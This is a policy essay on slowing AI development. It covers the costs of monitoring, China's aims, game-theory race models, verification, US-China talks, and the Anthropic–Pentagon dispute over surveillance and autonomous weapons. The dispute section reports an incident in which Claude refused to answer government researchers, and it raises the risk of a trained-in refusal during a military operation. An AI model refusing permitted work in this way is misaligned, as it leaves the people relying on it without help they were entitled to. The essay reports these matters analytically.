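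Monitoring may slow AI development more than the pauses did, because it continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that its new system for detecting dangerous behaviour uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If that activity took up half of the company's compute, monitoring would add a tenth to the total. By the formula above, that would mean a delay of two to four weeks, several times the delay implied by Alexander's 2 per cent. His estimate dates from 2025, when safety laws mainly required documents and evaluations. A law that required OpenAI's present level of monitoring would cause OpenAI almost no further delay, but it could considerably slow a competitor that monitors less.

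Voluntary pauses are an imperfect guide to compulsory ones. The companies chose what to stop and could resume as soon as their own staff were satisfied, whereas a regulator might take longer or lack the power to make exceptions. But if a law bound every American company, none would risk losing customers to the others by pausing.

### Whether rules speed adoption by building trust

Dorsey argues that some rules would speed up the adoption of AI by increasing trust in it. She relies partly on a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 72 per cent of respondents said that AI needs regulation. In their Stimson Center essay, Lisa Klaassen and Broderick McDonald cite the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trust AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. They want outside evaluation of AI systems, open governance and help for workers who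 lose their jobs, but concede that this path may look slower at first.

China combines strict AI rules with high trust in AI, which fits the argument, but Klaassen and McDonald themselves attribute that trust to experience. Over two decades, people in China have seen digital technology improve payments, healthcare and transport, so they expect the next technology to help them too. Many Americans remember stagnant wages and jobs that moved abroad. If experience explains most of the difference in trust, an audit law in Illinois will do little to narrow the gap, and protecting workers' incomes might do more.

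Distrust is only one reason to avoid AI. If a hospital doesn't use it because the software doesn't work with its patient records, a safety standard would only add paperwork. Estimates of how many firms use AI also differ so widely that it is hard to tell whether a law has affected adoption. Dorsey cites census data showing that about 10 per cent of American businesses have adopted AI, while the Stimson essay says that 40 per cent of firms in the United States and Europe have built it into their work.

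Evidence from other regulated industries would help, but advocates mostly offer single examples, such as the credit-card law of 1974. That law's effect is hard to isolate because cards were also becoming more convenient and more shops were accepting them. A better test would compare similar hospitals or employers on either side of a state border after one state adopts a clear standard for AI use. Laws like SB 53 can't provide that comparison, because people in every state use the same frontier models.

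## What China is aiming at, and whether it would match restraint

A six-month American pause would use up most of a seven-month lead only if China kept going at full speed. Many Americans assume it would. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, summarizes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. He adds that people who defend this view to him often start by saying they are not China experts.

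The claim that China won't slow down is about both what its leaders want and how they would respond to American restraint. If they mainly want AI in factories, they might lose little by limiting frontier models. Even if they want superhuman AI, they might accept limits if they feared it enough and trusted the United States to keep to the same limits.

### Factories or superhuman AI

China's biggest AI policy of recent years is AI+ (or AI Plus), a plan to apply AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025, with a target of 90 per cent penetration for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2030. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the economic goals for 2030 as an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank,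 told Thompson that China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology. But he said they see it as a help to many industries, and they judge new developments without assuming that AGI is coming.

China's public spending fits that description. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate about whether China is racing to AGI, the sceptic points out that a much-publicised Chinese "AI megaproject" spent only $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. RAND mentions an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, compared with $100 billion to $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project. Some influential people in China doubt even the economic case. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, finds a growing number of sceptics in the media, universities and policy circles who worry about hype, poor coordination and lost jobs.

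ChinaTalk's believer replies that in spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the Communist Party's Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence". The sceptic answers that the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the sense of superintelligence or something more ordinary, such as AI with many uses. Official documents that contain the phrase are therefore weak evidence that China is officially racing to build superhuman AI.

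The companies are much clearer about their aims. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Moonshot and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) both name AGI as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on what they call "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human intervention. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier.

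Chinese ideas of how AGI will arrive may also differ from American ones. Thompson quotes an essay by Zilan Qian in which Chinese scientists expect human-level intelligence to require interaction with the physical world, for example through robots. Many Americans expect an intelligence explosion in software. Qian suggests that people in each country imagine the future that suits their country's strengths, since China has factories but too few chips. If she is right, a treaty that limited only the largest training runs would restrict the American route to AGI more than the Chinese one.

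Both readings can be true, because one mostly describes the government and the other mostly describes companies. The government could still come to share the companies' ambition, and it can direct chips and money towards that goal. It could also become more cautious. Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, points out that China might be the first country to face large changes in its labour market from rapid nationwide adoption of AI, which would give its leaders a reason for restraint unrelated to the United States.

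### Chinese reactions to pacing

In June and July 2026, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slower development. Some mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but they prompted no official response, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*

Dario Amodei's September essay called for pacing AI development and tightening chip controls on China. Within days a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called it "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who see little difference between Amodei and the American officials who reject a moratorium, because in their view both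 want to contain China. One of these experts, the telecoms specialist Ma Jihua, said that companies struggling to stay ahead naturally want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that none of these companies would slow down themselves. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer, and it paused again later in September.

State newspapers choose which experts to quote, so these articles are better evidence of the official line than of Chinese opinion. Sheehan and Zhuang looked more widely and found scepticism about pacing, but not outright rejection. Some Chinese commentators questioned Amodei's motives and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible, as many Americans did. In private, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one response. Outsiders can't check those conversations,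 and people willing to talk to American researchers may be unusually open to cooperation.

Sheehan and Zhuang argue that if someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. The difference between the summer and September supports their argument, though the comparison is imperfect because Amodei's essay was also more detailed and attracted far more attention. An American law on pacing with no language about Chinese inferiority would test their explanation better.

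### Restrictions China already imposes

China has accepted slower AI development for its own reasons before, as with its 2023 rules on generative AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders have tended to tighten control when they felt confident about the country's technology and economy, and to loosen it in favor of growth when they felt behind. American measures that hold China back could therefore make its government less willing to restrain its own companies.

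China's official idea of AI safety only partly overlaps with the American one. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Chinese officials have so far treated model safety mainly as protecting the regime. One safety benchmark from a government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, also stresses national sovereignty, but it covers the risk of people losing control of AI as well. A model can pass a test on sovereignty and still help someone make a biological weapon, so an American negotiator would need to know what Chinese safety tests measure.

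Restrictions on open-weight models would be stronger evidence of restraint, because China gains so much influence from giving models away. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, with access only for approved users. He attributed this to a fear that Americans could use the models to attack Chinese networks. However, two days after his article appeared, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. JPMorgan, quoted by Qi, lists K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 among that summer's open-weight releases. Chinese officials may have been preparing restrictions, but companies were evidently still able to publish models near the frontier.

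If China does close its best models, it will be harder for criminals to obtain them and remove their safeguards, and for American testers to examine them.

### One choice, two games

Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, gives two standard descriptions of the American and Chinese positions. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best for each country whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, holding back is best if the other country does the same, and racing is best if it doesn't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

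The tables below give each outcome a value for the United States, followed by its value for China. **The numbers are invented for illustration.** In the prisoner's dilemma, racing carries no risk of losing control of AI:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, though each would get 6 if both held back.

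Now suppose that any race, by one country or both, has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. The expected value of every outcome that involves racing is halved, and the result is a stag hunt:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back too, but it still prefers to race if China races. With these numbers, the game changes when the chance of disaster passes 25 per cent, because racing alone is then worth less than 6. A smaller prize would have the same effect. If racing alone were worth only 5, the game would be a stag hunt even with no danger of disaster. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

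A stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each country has to trust the other enough. Let *q* be the chance that a race ends in disaster and *p* the chance, in American eyes, that China holds back. With the values above, the United States should hold back if

*p* > (1 − *q*) / 3*q*

If the risk of disaster is 50 per cent, the United States should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that China will too. It needs to be about 78 per cent sure of this if the risk is 30 per cent.

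The tables also treat the two countries as equals, although China is behind. An agreement to stop now could leave it in second place, as some of the Global Times' experts seem to suspect. If mutual restraint were worth only 4 to China, its leaders would still find racing alone attractive until the risk of disaster reached 50 per cent. Americans who want China to agree to a pause may therefore have to offer it something, such as a share of AI's economic benefits.

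Researchers disagree about which game fits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is

*U* = *m*₁ − *ψm*₂

where *m*₁ is its own AI capability, *m*₂ is its rival's, and *ψ* measures the rivalry. A country that pauses alone always loses security by this formula. But the formula has no term for losing control of AI, which the paper treats as a more distant danger, so it makes racing look better than it would to someone who thinks the danger is near. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes other researchers, among them Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They argue that racing raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

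Whether China would match restraint may also depend on what an agreement covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic games, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A country gains little by being the only one to skip a good test for biological weapons, so agreeing on tests should be easier than agreeing on speed.

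### What a race does to safety

The payoff tables offer only two choices, but a developer can be more or less careful. In 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. The model has these parts:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
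- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, is the enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

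If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams (*n*) or the enmity between them (*e*) rises. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, each chooses 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

Suppose instead that everyone knows all the capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting safety pays whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can be no more careful than

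*s* = Δ/*e*

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, a leading team that knows its rival's capability can set its safety level as high as the gap between them (up to 1) and still be sure of winning. That gap averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the risk. This happens because teams that know they are close have to cut safety to win, whereas teams that don't know have less reason to.

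Under the formula, doubling the lead doubles the level of safety the leader can choose, and so does halving the follower's enmity, which here means how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and China's enmity is 0.5, so that American developers can choose a safety level of 0.6. If new chip controls raised the lead to 0.36 but also raised the enmity to 0.65, the safety level would fall to 0.55, making the race more dangerous despite the wider lead.

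It also applies to domestic law. American developers can comply with a law that requires a safety level below Δ/*e* and still win the race. If the law requires more, a less careful follower can win, unless the follower accepts a similar law. Both sides of the American debate could accept this and still disagree about whether a given bill exceeds that level.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has one winner, that teams choose their safety levels once, and that they can't make agreements. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race of many rounds, in which players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. In a single round, two safe players get 1 each and two unsafe players get 2 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6. As in a prisoner's dilemma, each player always does better by being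 unsafe, but here both also do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe, which game theorists call a deadlock.

The risk of disaster accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance that they avoid disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the accumulated risk is above about 13 per cent. If both governments believed the risk was lower, they would have no reason to negotiate, however much they trusted each other.

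This qualifies the older model, in which a disaster is always among the worst outcomes for everyone and more safety always has some value. The experiment's title also suggests that players who fall behind are the most tempted to take risks. A game is very different from government policy, but the same effect among governments would be a problem for any plan that depends on keeping China far behind.

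### The security dilemma and verification

Chip controls can create a security dilemma even if neither government wants to attack the other. Because enmity depends partly on what each country does to protect itself, this dilemma also affects how careful AI developers can be.

AI makes the dilemma worse because the same model can often be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair networks or break into someone else's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). MacCarthy writes that China's leaders have similar fears about American attacks.

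A country that feels weak may also accept dangerous kinds of automation. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states losing ground might be drawn to systems like the Soviet "dead hand", a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They also point out that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

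Verification can reduce this fear. In the stag hunt above, the United States needs some confidence that China is holding back. Inspections or tests can provide it, though how much depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit | What the other country could check | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Released models, by repeating the tests | Use inside the laboratory before release |
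| A cap on the size of training runs | Large data centres, their power supply and chip purchases | Work divided among several sites or done on rented chips |
| A ban on recursive self-improvement | Little, without inspectors inside laboratories | Most of the research |
| Human control of military AI | Published doctrine and some exercises | Software settings, which soldiers could change quickly |

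Tests before release are the easiest of these to verify. The American government has already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, so it could check whether a Chinese developer had met a shared standard. It would learn much less about models that Chinese companies used only internally, and those may be the most important if recursive self-improvement takes off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might eventually help monitor arms control agreements, but an agreement to slow down before AGI arrives couldn't rely on its help.

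Armstrong and colleagues' result on information doesn't necessarily count against verification, because the harmful information in their model is about capability, and the teams can't use what they learn to make an agreement. A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut safety. Evidence that the rival keeps its promises would give the team a reason to keep its own. Inspectors could concentrate on whether a laboratory carried out the required tests and reveal as little as possible about the model's abilities, although the two are hard to separate completely.

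### The US-China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Before the meeting, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). If he was right about China, the two governments were closer to a deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, because both preferred carrying on over mutual restraint.

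They nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reported on 26 September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two texts are otherwise nearly the same, and both say that the countries will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither text limits what a company or government may build.

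On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda in which he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, but the summit in Shenzhen went ahead on 19 November. There, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

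Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He said competition would not affect this understanding.

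VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments also have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The same week in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

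By early December the two countries therefore had a dialogue, a planned incident channel and an unwritten principle on military AI, but no agreement to slow development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the principle in writing. The talks so far are fairly good evidence against the claim that China will refuse all cooperation on AI while chip controls remain. They are much weaker evidence on whether China would agree to a slowdown, which would require both countries to give up something valuable.

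### Domestic rules as a signal or a template

A domestic rule could show China that the United States means to hold back. A government that intended to race could still promise restraint at a summit, because the promise alone would do little to slow it down. A law that delays a country's own companies is more credible because a racing government would not want the delay. Chinese officials can read the law, and its requirements stay in force until Congress or a court removes them.

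Rules that barely slow AI development are the easiest to reconcile with competition, but for the same reason they are poor signals of restraint. A disclosure law that delays development by less than four days a year would hardly convince anyone in Beijing that the United States had stopped racing. A six-month pause would be far more convincing, but it would set the United States back badly in the race if China did not respond. Even a law that greatly slowed companies might not persuade Chinese leaders if it exempted secret government projects, or if Congress passed it together with new chip controls.

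Rules that impose little burden are more useful as a template for China. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set standards covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, and American cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face could host only those that passed. China could adopt a similar system or rely on the American one. It already reviews models for political content before release, so it would not have to build a review system from scratch.

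The United States has less to offer as a template because its federal review before release is voluntary. American negotiators can exchange testing methods with China now, but they would have more to propose if Congress had made some of the tests compulsory. Wong and Fedasiuk are sceptical of China's diplomacy, but they warn that if Washington stays out of setting standards, other countries may adopt Chinese rules that make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete.

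A template would work only for dangers that both governments recognise. Americans would not accept a test for loyalty to the Communist Party, and Chinese officials would probably refuse to let American inspectors into their best laboratories. A shared test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would avoid both problems, because each country could run it on the other's released models.

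Congress could also pass a law that requires tests and incident reports immediately and authorises limits on the speed of development that take effect only once China adopts comparable ones and both sides can verify them. American companies would not have to slow down alone, and China would know in advance what it would get in return for limiting its own development. But the law would not slow development until China agreed, and American opponents of the limits could keep them from ever taking effect by insisting on verification that no Chinese government would allow.

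## Whether competition justifies mass surveillance and autonomous weapons

Two proposed norms would bar the American government from using AI for mass surveillance of its own population and from letting AI choose and kill people without a human decision. Many Americans want their country to beat China so that free societies stay safe from unfree ones. A government that gave up freedoms to win might damage what it was competing to protect. This became a practical problem in 2026, in a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War.

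### How a contract term became a court case

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon saw no security risk in these terms at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

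That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

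Anthropic gave different reasons for keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company as saying that current models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons". Better models could remove that objection, but not the company's objection to mass domestic surveillance, which it called "a violation of fundamental rights".

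Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since he would be treating the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

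Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

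Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One dates from 2010 and concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The courts reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The 2010 provision | The 2018 act |
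| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude once the military has it? | No, it has no access to deployed models | It trains the models and could in theory push updates |
| Did the government unlawfully retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won by two votes to one |

Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. They thought it was, partly because Claude had once refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident.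 The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed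 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon has meanwhile got most of what it wanted. By May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI in classified systems. In June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). But the government as a whole has not stopped dealing with Anthropic. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted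 public-sector security teams can now use the company's latest cybersecurity model through a government cloud service.

### Patel's argument from the purpose of the race

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, argued that competition with China could not excuse what the government had done. His argument has four steps:

1. Americans want their country to win the AI race so that free and open societies can defend themselves.
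2. In a free society, companies and citizens are truly private, so they may refuse to serve the state on terms they find morally objectionable.
3. A government that tries to destroy a company for refusing to assist with mass surveillance takes that freedom away.
4. Winning the race therefore cannot justify such coercion, because the coercion removes the reason for wanting to win.

He asks whether Americans are racing the Chinese Communist Party "just so that we can adopt the most ghoulish parts of their system". He answers the objection that Americans elect their government by arguing that winning an election does not give leaders a right to citizens' help in violating other citizens' rights.

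The conclusion follows only if the first premise states the main reason for wanting to win, but many people have other reasons. Someone who fears Chinese missiles would want the United States to stay ahead even if it became less free. The argument works best against people who appeal to freedom, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that the free world's survival was at stake.

Freedom is also a matter of degree. A United States that had bullied one AI company would still have elections, a hostile press and judges who rule against the president, so most people who value freedom would still prefer it to win. Coercing one company weakens the reason for competing but doesn't remove it. Permanent mass surveillance would do far more damage, because it would reach every citizen and make it risky to exercise other freedoms. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against surveillance than against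 the treatment of one company.

### What the government gets right

Patel concedes that in Hegseth's place he would probably have turned down the deal too. He imagines Elon Musk selling Starlink access to the Pentagon under a Democratic president, while reserving the right to cancel if he decided that the military was fighting a war Congress had not authorised. This would let one businessman shut off a system that soldiers depended on, even though the condition sounds reasonable. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they cannot remove Musk or Amodei.

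As an example of how a supplier's veto might work, Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to one of the company's limits if the Pentagon called in real time to ask. An officer with two minutes to act can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But Lin found that the limits were only written terms. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or shut down a model it has delivered, so an officer could have gone ahead without permission and left any legal dispute for later.

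A more serious danger is that a model might refuse because of how its developer trained it, without anyone at the company doing anything at the time. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it. These tests should reveal many refusals, but perhaps not one that would occur only in an unusual battle.

Hegseth's other argument, from his order to build AI into military systems, is that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. He may well be right about many uses. Software that plans deliveries of fuel and spare parts could be worth having a year before a rival does, even if someone has to correct its mistakes. With weapons, whether he is right depends on what a mistake would destroy. His comparison doesn't fit mass surveillance, because opponents of surveillance fear a system that does exactly what its users intend.

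These arguments give the Pentagon good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin accepted it was free to do, but they do not explain why it also had to forbid its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

The penalties may make it harder to compete with China. In October, 17 former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, told the appeals court that its ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also expected the ruling to discourage developers from adopting safeguards, since any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

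Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the threat from frontier models. Patel discusses one version of this argument, that no government would let a private company that had built nuclear weapons dictate terms to the military. He replies that AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb, and that free societies banned particular dangerous uses of industry without letting the state requisition any factory it liked. He also points out that the government could turn to half a dozen other developers, but agrees that private control would be unacceptable if only one company could build overwhelmingly powerful AI.

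### Domestic surveillance

Watching its own citizens does very little to help a country compete with a foreign rival. Mass surveillance would not bring superhuman AI sooner, spread AI through the economy or win customers abroad, and Zilan Qian doubts that it gives even Chinese laboratories better training data. Its closest link to the race is counterintelligence, since monitoring everyone might catch more of the spies who steal models. But a government could instead protect laboratories by vetting their staff and getting warrants against suspects. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* supports using AI for lawful counterintelligence. Domestic surveillance is therefore one of the clearest cases for the separability claim.

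The military replied that Anthropic did not need a separate limit because mass surveillance is already illegal. Patel thinks this reply is naive. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials had argued that all the records were relevant because some might prove useful later.

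Patel says that some forms of mass surveillance are also legal, because the Fourth Amendment does not protect data people share with banks, phone companies or email providers, and the government can buy such data in bulk. He overstates the gap in Fourth Amendment protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get records of where someone's phone has been. That ruling was narrow, however, and did not address purchases.

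Until recently, no agency had enough staff to examine all this material, which protected people regardless of what the law allowed. Patel estimates that using an AI model to process footage from all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes the model processes one frame every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. At 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, each camera would cost about $315 a year. He expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall by 90% each year, which would reduce the total to $300 million in two years.

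The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining video from private owners and transmitting it, which would not fall nearly as fast. Even so, the first year would cost a small fraction of US defence spending.

Falling costs also weaken the comparison with wartime emergencies, in which democracies have restricted freedoms and later restored them. Rationing ends partly because it is expensive and people resent it. Officials would have less reason to end a surveillance system that cost less every year and that most people never noticed. In a long rivalry with China, there is also no obvious point at which to shut it down.

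### Autonomous weapons

China's surveillance of its own people puts no pressure on the United States to do the same, but Chinese autonomous weapons might. A drone that chooses its own targets can react faster than one that waits for an operator, and it can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. An army that needed a human to approve every shot could lose many soldiers, and perhaps the war, to an army that had such drones.

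Patel's argument therefore applies much less readily to weapons. A free country can defend itself with autonomous weapons and remain free, but it might not if it lost. The main danger to freedom is that a government will turn such weapons on its own people. He recalls that East German border guards refused to shoot at the crowds leaving East Berlin in 1989, whereas obedient machines would have fired.

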